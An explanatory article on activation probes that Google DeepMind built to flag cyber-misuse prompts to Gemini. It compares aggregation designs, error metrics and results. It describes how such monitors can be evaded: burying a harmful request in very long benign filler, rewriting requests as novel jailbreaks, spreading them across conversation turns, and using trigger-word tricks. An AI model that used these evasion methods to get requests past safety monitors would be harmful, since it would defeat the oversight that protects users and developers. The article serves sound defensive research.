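# Activation probes for detecting cyber-misuse prompts in Google DeepMind's Gemini

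## What the probes detect and how a probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. Google uses such probes in Gemini, its family of language models, to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built and tested probes, and reports that their findings informed the ones now running in the versions of Gemini open to users. The paper came out in January 2026, and its current figures are from the 10 February revision. The main experiments use Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Gemini models have since replaced.

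The probe's task is to flag attack requests as they reach Gemini and let everything else through. This is difficult because many benign prompts resemble attacks. One attack prompt in the paper asks how to carry out an SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a website's input fields, while a benign prompt asks how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in the software Apache Struts. Programmers also ask Gemini to check their code for the same flaws an intruder would look for, and students on security training sites ask how exploits work. Kramár and colleagues call these benign look-alikes hard negatives. Plain coding requests are far more common, and they also share some features with attack requests.

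*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has published a safety framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use, because a model that can find a vulnerability helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it. If an attacker and a defender send Gemini the same prompt, neither a probe nor any other prompt classifier can tell them apart.

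### Why Google adds a monitor

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests as a first line of defence, but this training often fails, so they also need a separate monitor to check the traffic. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, so a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusal) can still bring them out. Kramár and colleagues also judge current training methods not robust enough. They cite 2025 work by Milad Nasr and others, who found that attackers who know a defence and adapt to it can get past most existing defences.

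The obvious monitor is a second language model. An engineer instructs it to "decide whether this request is cyber misuse" or something similar, attaches the user's prompt, and uses its answer as the verdict. Such a language-model classifier is easy to set up and copes well with unfamiliar material, but it has to process every prompt in full, and nearly all prompts have nothing to do with attacks. If it is about as capable as the model it guards, it can double the cost of serving each request. A smaller classifier costs less, but the expense is still considerable. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the extra cost of screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku at about 25%.

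A probe avoids most of this expense because the guarded model has already done the heavy computation.

### From activations to a decision

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it, so the vector comes to reflect the token's meaning in context. For example, the word "injection" ends up with a different vector in a question about vaccines than in one about databases. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation at that layer. Kramár and colleagues take activations from a single layer, halfway through the model.

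Suppose that a prompt $S$ has $n$ tokens, and write $x_j$ for the activation of token number $j$. The simplest design in the paper, the linear mean probe, consists of a weight vector $w$ with as many entries as an activation. The probe multiplies each entry of $x_j$ by the matching entry of $w$ and adds up the products, which gives one score for the token. It then averages the scores over the prompt:

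$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

The rule that turns many token scores into one prompt score is the aggregation. Here it is a plain mean, and other probes use other rules. To get a decision, the probe adds a constant $b$ to the prompt score and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. It flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

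$$\sigma(f(S) + b) > \tau$$

For example, if a prompt's three tokens score 3, 1 and −1, their mean is 1. Adding $b = -0.5$ gives 0.5, and the sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the probe flags the prompt if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. When the probe flags a prompt, Google can run a countermeasure before Gemini continues with an answer.

Training sets the values of $w$ and $b$ using prompts labeled as attack or benign. It adjusts them until the sigmoid gives values near 1 for attacks and near 0 for benign prompts, with a penalty (the cross-entropy loss) that grows steeply for confident mistakes. Training the probe does not change Gemini. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and a token's score measures how far its activation lies along that direction. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the language model already represents something like "this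 is an attack request" in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

Gemini already computes the activations to answer the prompt, so the probe adds only the weighted sums and the average. This saving depends on the probe using the model that is already handling the prompt. In a LessWrong note posted alongside *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by DeepMind's interpretability team, Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the paper, advises using a language model for most classification tasks. Engels sees an advantage for probes where speed and cost matter, or where the model's own output might not be trustworthy. Screening a public chatbot's traffic is a clear example of a task where speed and cost matter.

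### Misses and false alarms

A probe's false alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Its miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of attack prompts that it lets through. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ catches more attacks but also flags more prompts from innocent users.

Attack requests are rare, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than caught attacks. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, a probe with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 benign prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real attack. (These numbers are illustrative; Google has not published the true proportion of attacks in its traffic.) For this reason, Kramár and colleagues treat a false alarm on ordinary traffic as much worse than a missed attack when they choose thresholds,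 though they tolerate occasional false alarms on hard negatives.

### Earlier probes

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information each layer of a neural network holds. The idea of using them to guard a deployed model is more recent, and two studies from 2025 made it look much more practical.

The Anthropic study by Cunningham and colleagues dealt with biological weapons. The team trained on about 70,000 prompts generated by Claude models. Half were attempts to extract weapons information and half were harmless, and many were disguised by jailbreak templates, ciphers or a change of language. They tested on roughly 4,000 further prompts built from dangerous questions, some with disguises absent from the training data, and another 2,500 that human testers had written to break an earlier defence. They compared probes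 on a large Claude 3 model with separate classifiers that cost between 0.6% and 25% as much to run as the large model. They mainly scored performance at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters in production.

The best probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the large model's size, with almost no added computation. One of them kept a running average of the token scores and used the highest value that average reached. Another appended a question about biological harm to the prompt and used the activation at the end of that question. The plain mean probe described above did worse than even the smallest classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that nobody had yet deliberately attacked these probes. The human testers had been working against other models and did not know about the probes.

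In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) aimed more broadly to detect any conversation in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, from medical advice to network intrusions. They trained their probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, using synthetic examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six outside datasets that included medical notes, mental-health posts and records of tool use. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the team checked samples of its labels by hand.

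Averaged over the six datasets, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the probes did as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the compute. But with false alarms held to 1%, the kind of strict setting a public service needs, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms directly affect users, and proposed using the probe as a first filter before a check that takes more compute.

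Some hand-written trick prompts misled the probe. The word "emergency" was enough to make it flag a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona.

### The gap between training and use

The Barcelona prompt is a small-scale example of the problem that Kramár and colleagues set out to solve. They found that probes trained on short prompts fail on some of the prompts a deployed Gemini receives, especially very long ones. Users can paste whole code repositories into Gemini, up to about a million tokens, with a single harmful request somewhere inside.

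The linear mean probe averages scores across all tokens, so a long harmless text can mask a harmful request. If $b$ is zero, a request of 20 tokens that each score 4 has a mean of 4, and the sigmoid gives 0.98. Adding 980 harmless tokens that each score −1 lowers the mean to −0.9 and the sigmoid to 0.29, even though the harmful words and their scores are the same. In a prompt of a million tokens, the request has practically no effect on the mean. In the DeepMind tests, the linear mean probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts.

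A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on, and length is only one example. Attackers also rewrite their requests as jailbreaks or spread them over several turns of a conversation, and Kramár and colleagues state that they did not fully solve either problem. Other researchers have found the same weakness in probes for malicious prompts generally. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites one study in which such probes scored above 98% on familiar data while relying on trigger words and stock phrasings, and another in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, when tested on a dataset absent from training. McKenzie and colleagues described their probes as generalising robustly. The two findings are compatible, because McKenzie's test sets differed from the training data in style and subject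 but contained nothing like a million-token prompt.

The DeepMind study applies probes only to the user's prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation. It leaves probes on Gemini's answers to future work and does not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with classifiers that judge an answer in the context of its conversation, which makes it harder to hide a harmful exchange behind innocuous wording. Fortune (2026) reported that the cyber-misuse probes Anthropic announced in February monitor Claude while it generates its response. When a prompt is a million tokens long, the result of an input probe depends heavily on how it combines the token scores.

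## Choosing an architecture that works on very long prompts

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request, so most of the alternatives that Kramár and colleagues tried let a small part of the prompt determine the score. But a small part of a harmless prompt can then cause a false positive. The designs differ mainly in how they balance missed harmful requests against false positives.

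### Running averages and attention

The smallest change is to train a linear mean probe as before and replace the mean only when the probe is in use. The running-average probe from Anthropic, called the exponential moving average (EMA) probe, works this way. Write $s_j = w^{\top}x_j$ for the score of token $j$. The probe reads the scores in order and updates the average with each one:

$$E_0 = 0, \qquad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}$$

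The prompt's score is the highest value that $E_j$ reaches. Both teams set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the latest token gets half the weight in the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on. Text a few dozen tokens back has practically no influence, which solves the dilution problem. But with so much weight on one token, a single stray score can raise the average.

The attention probe instead learns which tokens deserve weight. It first passes each activation through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, here with two layers of width 100. The result is a shorter vector $y_j$, which can capture combinations of features that a single weighted sum would miss. The probe then has several heads, each with two learned vectors. A head's value vector $v_h$ gives each token a score, $v_h^{\top}y_j$, and its query vector $q_h$ gives the token a weight, $\exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)$. Each head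 computes a weighted average, and the probe adds up the $H$ heads:

$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)\, v_h^{\top}y_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)}$$

Dividing by the total weight in this way is called a softmax.

An invented example shows what happens as a prompt grows. Suppose a probe with one head flags any prompt that scores above zero. An attack request takes up 50 tokens, each scoring +8, and all other tokens score −2. The attack tokens each have weight $\exp(5)$, about 148, and the others have weight $\exp(0)$, which is 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the attack tokens hold 89% of the total weight, and the score is

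$$\frac{50e^{5}\cdot 8 + 950\cdot(-2)}{50e^{5}+950} \approx +6.9$$

A plain mean would give −1.5, so the weights are what make the score positive at this length. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, though, the other 899,950 tokens are so numerous that the attack's share of the weight falls to 0.8% and the score falls to −1.9. The score crosses zero at a prompt length of about 30,000 tokens.

If the weights stay within a fixed range, no choice of them prevents this at every prompt length. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the exponents differ by at most $\delta$, no token in a prompt of $n$ tokens can have a share above $e^{\delta}/n$. They also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused its attention on the right item at those sizes, but the attention spread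 out as they kept doubling the set. In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, they measured an average $\delta$ of 5.7 across the attention heads on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap of 5 in the example is therefore not unusually small, although a probe's heads could behave differently from a language model's.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that for the important tokens to keep a fixed share of the attention weight, the gap between their scores and the other tokens' scores has to grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. For the 50 attack tokens to hold half the weight, the gap must be $\ln(950/50) \approx 2.9$ in the 1,000-token prompt and $\ln(899{,}950/50) \approx 9.8$ in the 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts does not require the probe to learn the larger gap.

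Dilution also affects safety classifiers that are themselves language models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and measured how many the classifiers still caught. The average share caught fell from 76% in inputs of 256 words to 25% in inputs of about 32,000 words. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful text, the average fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmless filler rather than from length.

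### Taking the maximum

MultiMax, the first of the DeepMind designs, drops the weights. Each head takes its single highest token score, and the probe adds up the heads:

$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^{\top}y_j$$

In the example, the score is +8 whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 900,000. Harmless text cannot lower a maximum.

Benign text can raise the maximum score, however. If a single token in a benign prompt scores +3, the maximum is at least +3 and the probe flags the prompt. This is more likely in long prompts. Suppose one benign token in a million scores above zero, independently of the others. Then about 0.1% of benign 1,000-token prompts contain such a token, but 59% of benign 900,000-token prompts do. A threshold that produces few false positives on short prompts can therefore be far too low for long ones, and Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts.

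It also matters whether the probe uses the maximum during training or only afterwards. In an attention probe, a benign token's high value barely affects the output if the token's weight is low, so training does little to reduce that value. Switching to a maximum afterwards discards the weights, and the high value can then determine the output. This would explain why an attention-trained probe flagged 44% of benign long prompts when the DeepMind team switched it to MultiMax aggregation, compared with 8% for a probe trained with MultiMax from the start.

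Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, give a theoretical reason to train with a maximum. They study detectors for false statements in language-model answers, where only $s$ of $T$ tokens may carry the evidence. Averaging shrinks the training signal from those tokens, and they prove that the squared size of the gradient is larger under a maximum by a factor of order $(T/s)^2$. Their proof assumes that all other tokens contribute exactly zero, which excludes benign tokens that happen to score high. The result therefore supports using a maximum to learn from rare evidence but does not address false alarms.

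### Averaging within short windows

A compromise is to average over a few neighbouring tokens and then take the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues had tried this with plain means. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention in the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, which has 10 heads and a window of 10 tokens. For the window ending at token $t$, head $h$ computes

$$\bar v_{h,t} = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)\, v_h^{\top}y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)}$$

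Each head then takes the highest value among its windows, and the probe adds these values together. The team chose this design for its further experiments and calls it the selected probe.

The other 899,990 tokens cannot dilute an average over ten tokens. The 50-token attack fills whole windows, so its score stays at +8. The benign token at +3 now shares its window with nine tokens at −2. If all ten have equal weight, the average is −1.5, well below the threshold. But if the benign token had weight $\exp(5)$ and its neighbours had weight 1, the window would average +2.7 and the probe would still flag the prompt.

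### Results on prompts of 900,000 tokens

To test the designs, Kramár and colleagues built long prompts out of code. They started from ordinary coding requests by Gemini users, with personal information removed, and had Gemini recall several GitHub repositories related to each request. They kept only those with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was nearly as long as Gemini accepts. The benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, with a maximum of 1,040,000. They built the attack prompts in a similar way from harmful requests, which they inserted at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

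| Probe | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, EMA with maximum | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Selected design, 20 heads | 5.19% | 1.0% |
| Selected probe, MultiMax in use | 1.73% | 1.85% |
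| Selected design, 20 heads, MultiMax in use | 0.0% | 6.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

All of these probes except the one in the last row were trained only on short prompts. The results closely match the arithmetic. Both probes that average over the whole prompt miss nearly every attack, while those that rely on a maximum catch nearly every attack but often flag harmless code. Only the windowed probes keep both misses and false alarms low. Their success also shows that Gemini's activations still carry the evidence of an attack at this length, so the attention probe loses that evidence when it combines the tokens.

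The 20-head MultiMax probe is the most extreme case, flagging 82% of harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues do not explain why doubling the number of heads makes the probe so much worse. One possible reason is that every head's maximum rises in a long prompt and the probe adds these increases together. Chance may also contribute, because MultiMax results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

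The table shows that the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts but missed 88% of attacks. The paper's text describes this problem wrongly. It introduces MultiMax by saying that attention probes "overtrigger" on long prompts, which would mean too many false alarms. The explanation that follows, that taking a maximum keeps the signal from being diluted, is consistent with the table.

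The number of attack prompts behind these rates is also unclear. The paper lists 1,718 long attack prompts in its test split, but elsewhere reports that only 436 remained in total after the team removed requests that also appeared in the training data. For every probe trained on short prompts, the miss rate matches a whole number of misses out of 231. If 231 is the true size, the selected probe missed seven attacks and its MultiMax variant missed four, a difference too small to rank them. The rates for benign prompts fit the stated total of 812, of which the selected probe flagged ten.

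The two error rates also depend on the threshold. When the team repeated the comparison with a lower penalty for misses, the selected probe flagged 0.37% of the benign long prompts and missed 9.96% of the attacks. The attention probe missed 92% of the attacks, so a modest change of threshold would not fix it. All of the filler in the test is code, which is sensible for a cyber-misuse monitor, but the test doesn't show how often the probe would flag a long legal file or a novel.

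### Where short windows do worse

The ranking can change on other tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean, softmax and attention probes detected high-stakes conversations better than probes that used a maximum or a maximum of rolling means. They suggest that judging the stakes requires broader context than a few intense tokens provide. Kramár and colleagues found attention slightly ahead of the selected design on public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979 on Gemma 2 9B. Windows are useful when the evidence is concentrated in one place and the prompts in use are much longer than those in training.

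He, Sel and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a paper with several Anthropic co-authors. They argue that a few salient words can still dominate the highest window, so a biologist's harmless question full of technical terms can set off the probe. Their alternative takes the unweighted mean of each 16-token window, then averages the eight highest means. Training also penalises uneven window scores on benign texts. The windows may overlap, so 23 consecutive suspicious tokens can fill all eight.

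He and colleagues rebuilt the selected design on three open models and tested it on conversations about chemical and biological weapons. They scored the probes by a version of AUROC that covers only false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the selected design scored 70% on the chemical tests and their own method scored 82%. On one set of biology conversations, the selected design scored 20% and their method 68%. The selected design scored highest on another biology test with Gemma 2. These conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the results suggest that the selected design may struggle with technical vocabulary in prompts of moderate length. Nobody has reported how the eight-window average performs on a million tokens.

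### Training on long prompts instead

The DeepMind team also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of the attacks and flagged 1.17% of the benign prompts, both slightly lower than the selected probe's rates. An attention probe can therefore handle a million tokens if it is trained on long prompts.

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. With short prompts, the team computes the activations once, stores them on disk and loads the whole training set into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training. Every step then uses all of the data. Long prompts produce too many activations for this, because each token has its own. Google has not published the size of Gemini's activations, but if each one held 4,000 numbers of two bytes, a single million-token prompt would take up 8 gigabytes and a few hundred would take up terabytes. The team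 had to keep moving batches between the host computer's memory and the accelerators, which spent much of their time waiting. A custom loading system increased the accelerators' utilisation about fivefold, but training on long prompts remained expensive.

The researchers trained each architecture from 100 random starting points and also ran an automated search through thousands of designs, and each of those runs would cost 22 times as much. That increase might be acceptable for a single final probe, since the original cost is small.

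Using an attention probe on a long prompt is much cheaper. Inside a language model, every token has its own query and compares it with all earlier tokens, so the work grows with the square of the length. A probe's query is the same for every token, which allows a simple running update. Write $a_n = q^{\top}y_n$ for the exponent of token $n$, $v_n$ for its value, $Z_n$ for the total weight so far and $A_n$ for the weighted average so far. When the next token arrives, the probe computes

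$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{a_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{a_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

and can then discard the token's activation. The total work grows in proportion to the length, and the memory needed stays constant at two numbers per head. In practice the probe stores the logarithm of $Z_n$, because the sum of exponentials could otherwise overflow. The selected probe works in much the same way, except that it keeps the last ten tokens' scores and the highest window so far.

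The update also shows how harmless tokens dilute an attack token's effect. In the earlier example, if the first attack token arrives after 950 harmless ones, it moves the average from −2 to about −0.65. If it arrives after 899,950, it moves the average by less than 0.002.

### The AlphaEvolve search

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model to write variations on a program, scores each one automatically, and gives the model the best ones as examples for the next round. The team started with a basic attention probe, and one large run produced and tested about 2,500 architectures.

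Early in the run, AlphaEvolve rediscovered MultiMax, except that it combined the heads using learned weights instead of a plain sum. This early variant missed 7.79% of the long attacks and flagged 1.11% of the benign long prompts. The final design applies an MLP to each token, then multiplies each of the token's features by a learned gate, a positive number that can strengthen or suppress the feature. It then takes both the maximum and the minimum of every feature across the prompt and combines them in a weighted sum, so that strong evidence against an attack can count as well as strong evidence for one. Penalties in training keep the weights small and push the features to differ from one another. This version missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the benign long prompts, slightly worse than the selected probe on both measures.

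According to the paper, the search closed about half of the gap in test error between the attention probe and the best possible performance. Some random starting points suit the scoring rule better than others, and the researchers believe that a large early drop in error came from selecting lucky runs. They reduced this effect by training each candidate several times, but the final programs still improved less on the main tests than they had on the search's scoring rule. Late in the run, the programs filled up with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The team attributes these comments to one of its prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

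The AlphaEvolve designs were trained only on short prompts, as the paper states, but the score used to select them included errors on long prompts. According to the main text, the score left out false alarms on long benign prompts, but the appendix lists them with a weight of 40, along with a weight of 4 for missed long attacks. On either account, the search favoured designs that did well on long prompts, so their long-prompt results are weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts alone.

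Kramár and colleagues retrained the designs on their final training data. They think the overlap probably did little harm, because the designs also did well on a different model and different datasets. Those datasets cover tasks such as judging ethical scenarios and sorting news, and do not test million-token prompts.

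## Training the probe and measuring its errors

The DeepMind team trained its probes on 3,175 examples, far fewer than the roughly 70,000 prompts Cunningham and colleagues used. The examples were 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short attacks. The ordinary prompts come from coding and chat traffic, with personal information removed, and from the data Google uses to fine-tune Gemini. A probe can be trained on so few examples because Gemini's activations already represent features of the prompt, and the probe only has to learn which of those features go with attacks.

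### The training recipe

The DeepMind team computes the activations once and saves them to disk, so it can test new probe designs quickly on a small group of accelerators. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers recommend recomputing the activations during training instead. The DeepMind team thinks this is because Anthropic's probes read many layers at once, which would make the saved files many times larger. Researchers also haven't settled which activations are best to read. In tests on open models, He and colleagues got better results from the separate outputs of a layer's attention and MLP parts than from the residual stream, the running total that most probes use.

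The team lowers the cross-entropy loss in small steps using AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and pulls the weights towards zero. The learning rate is 0.0001 and the weight decay is 0.003. Training stops after 1,000 steps, each using all the examples.

The team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, called seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, which are prompts used in neither training nor the final test. They used the same data to set the threshold.

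### What the test prompts contain

The final test covers nine kinds of prompt. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points each kind adds to the selected probe's weighted error, a single score explained below.

| Test set | Test prompts | Selected probe's error | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 33,132 | 0.7% flagged | 0.31 |
| Ordinary, long | 812 | 1.23% flagged | 0.54 |
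| Hard negatives, short | 149 (inferred) | 6.71% flagged | 0.12 |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 61 (inferred) | 11.48% flagged | 0.20 |
| Attacks, short | 431 (inferred) | 8.58% missed | 0.15 |
| Attacks, long | 231 (inferred) | 3.03% missed | 0.05 |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 259 (inferred) | 26.25% missed | 0.46 |
| Attacks, known jailbreaks | 17,108 | 2.41% missed | 0.04 |
| Attacks, newly rewritten | 431 | 42.46% missed | 0.74 |

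The training list contains no long prompts or disguised attacks, so the tests on those prompts show how well a probe handles kinds of input it was not trained on. The team also deliberately used different kinds of short ordinary prompts for training, validation and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. The validation prompts were unrelated to coding, while the test prompts were all coding requests. The team therefore never adjusted the threshold to coding requests, the ordinary prompts most likely to resemble attacks.

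Experts also collected and labelled the short hard negatives. The multi-turn hard negatives are synthetic conversations about security that seem to lead up to an attack but never become malicious. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic too, so the results on them may not carry over to real conversations.

The paper doesn't give sizes for the hard-negative sets, and some of the sizes it gives for attacks don't fit its error rates. The inferred sizes in the table are the ones that turn the published percentages into whole numbers of prompts. For example, the false alarm rate on multi-turn hard negatives is a whole number out of 61 for all 16 classifiers in the main results, including 7 of 61 (11.48%) for the selected probe. The multi-turn attack rates fit a set of 259 in the same way. The two sizes add up to 320, the number of multi-turn test prompts that the paper lists as attacks, so that row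 of the paper's table probably combines attacks and hard negatives.

The same mixing could explain why the training list has no category for synthetic multi-turn hard negatives, even though the team describes training on them. Some of the 41 multi-turn "attacks" may be hard negatives.

### The weighted error

The team combined the nine error rates into one number to set a threshold and compare designs. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5 and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. They explain these weights in the paper by saying that "true negatives are very rare", which must be a slip, since the rare cases are attacks.

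Write $O$ for the average false alarm rate on the two ordinary sets, $H$ for the average on the two hard-negative sets and $M$ for the average miss rate on the five attack sets. The weighted error is then

$$\frac{50\,O + 2\,H + 5\,M}{57}$$

For the selected probe, $O$ is 0.965%, $H$ is 9.095% and $M$ is 16.546%, which gives

$$\frac{50 \times 0.965 + 2 \times 9.095 + 5 \times 16.546}{57} \approx 2.6\%$$

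The published figure is 2.64%, and rounding in the individual rates can explain the difference. The paper's formula does not show that the rates are averaged within each group first. If each of the nine sets had its full weight instead, the result would be 4.2%. Averaging within groups first also reproduces the published scores of the other probes.

This affects how much each set counts. There are two ordinary sets but five attack sets, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary set counts as much as 25 extra points of misses on an attack set. One extra point of false alarms on a hard-negative set counts as much as one extra point of misses on an attack set, even though the nominal weights are 2 for hard negatives and 5 for attacks.

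Because attacks are so rare, one missed attack counts far more in the score than one false alarm, even though the miss rate has the smaller weight. In the earlier example of a million prompts that include 100 attacks, one more percentage point of misses lets one more attack through, while one more point of false alarms flags about 10,000 more innocent prompts. With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

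For each probe, the team chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted error on the validation data. The paper lists validation splits for long prompts, but according to its appendix on AlphaEvolve, the team used long prompts only for evaluation in the main experiments. If the appendix is right, the team set each probe's threshold without using long prompts.

### How the selected probe does on shorter prompts

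The selected probe flags 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and misses 8.58% of short attacks. In the example of a million prompts containing 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag roughly 7,000 innocent prompts. The true number of false alarms could be lower, because the test uses only coding requests, while a public chatbot also receives many prompts about recipes and homework.

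The false-alarm rate is much higher on hard negatives, at 6.71% for short prompts and 11.48% for conversations. More training on such examples might help, but He et al. found that false alarms on harmless biology questions persisted even in probes trained on a lot of harmless biology. They attribute this to how the probes combine their token scores.

Multi-turn attacks are harder to catch than short ones. The selected probe was trained on at most 41 multi-turn examples and misses 26.25% of these attacks. The running-average (EMA) linear probe misses only 5.41%, but it does so by flagging most conversations about security, including 75.41% of the benign ones.

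Deliberate disguise remains a serious weakness, since the selected probe misses 2.41% of attacks altered with known jailbreaks and 42.46% of newly rewritten ones.

The weighted errors of the other designs are 2.53% for the final AlphaEvolve design, 3.53% for the attention probe, 5.35% for MultiMax and 6.18% for the linear mean probe. The attention probe has a lower weighted error than MultiMax even though it misses 88% of long attacks, because those misses add only 1.5 percentage points. MultiMax flags 7.76% of long ordinary prompts, which adds 3.4 points to its weighted error. Different weights could put MultiMax ahead of the attention probe.

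### Seeds and statistical significance

The team used a bootstrap to check whether lucky seeds could explain the differences between designs. It repeatedly drew new sets of 100 seeds from the existing results, picked the best seed in each set by validation error, and counted how often one design beat another on the test data. The selected probe beat both linear probes every time, the attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, and MultiMax more than 99.9% of the time.

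The top designs cannot be ranked in this way, because the selected probe beat the final AlphaEvolve design in 51% of the draws and its own MultiMax variant in 48%. The MultiMax variant has a slightly lower weighted error, at 2.50%, but the team did not select it because its results vary more from seed to seed. The paper overstates one comparison when it describes all the top methods as significantly better than every baseline. It reports only that the MultiMax variant beat the attention probe in more than 91% of the draws, short of the usual 95%.

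The choice of architecture matters much more than the choice of seed. Picking the best seed on validation data lowered the weighted error by 0.8 points on average compared with the median seed, and by 0.3 points for a typical design. With both at their median seeds, the best architecture's error is nearly 4 points lower than the linear mean probe's. The paper's text gives the best architecture's median-seed error as 2.5%, while the lowest median-seed error in its table is 2.7%, but the conclusion is the same with either number.

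Part of that gap may come from the training settings, which the team tuned for attention probes, which have at least ten times as many weights as a linear probe. The team blames the same settings for its linear probe's poor results in a separate test on an open model. Better settings could not stop a plain average from diluting a short request in a million tokens, but those long attacks account for only 1.7 of the linear probe's 6.18 points.

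Validation can also miss a good seed. The best of the 100 attention probes had a test error of 1.8%, about half the error of the one the team picked and lower than the 2.2% of the best probe with the selected design. An attention probe would be very unlikely to score that well without catching many more of the long attacks, so at least one probably generalised to long prompts by chance. Nobody could have identified it in advance with this validation data. The team suggests that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

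### The size of the test sets

The probes' error bars reflect only how much the results would change with different seeds. They leave out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts, which is large for the multi-turn hard negatives. If the probe flagged 7 of 61 multi-turn conversations, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 22%. For the short hard negatives, with 10 flagged out of an inferred 149, the interval runs from about 4% to 12%.

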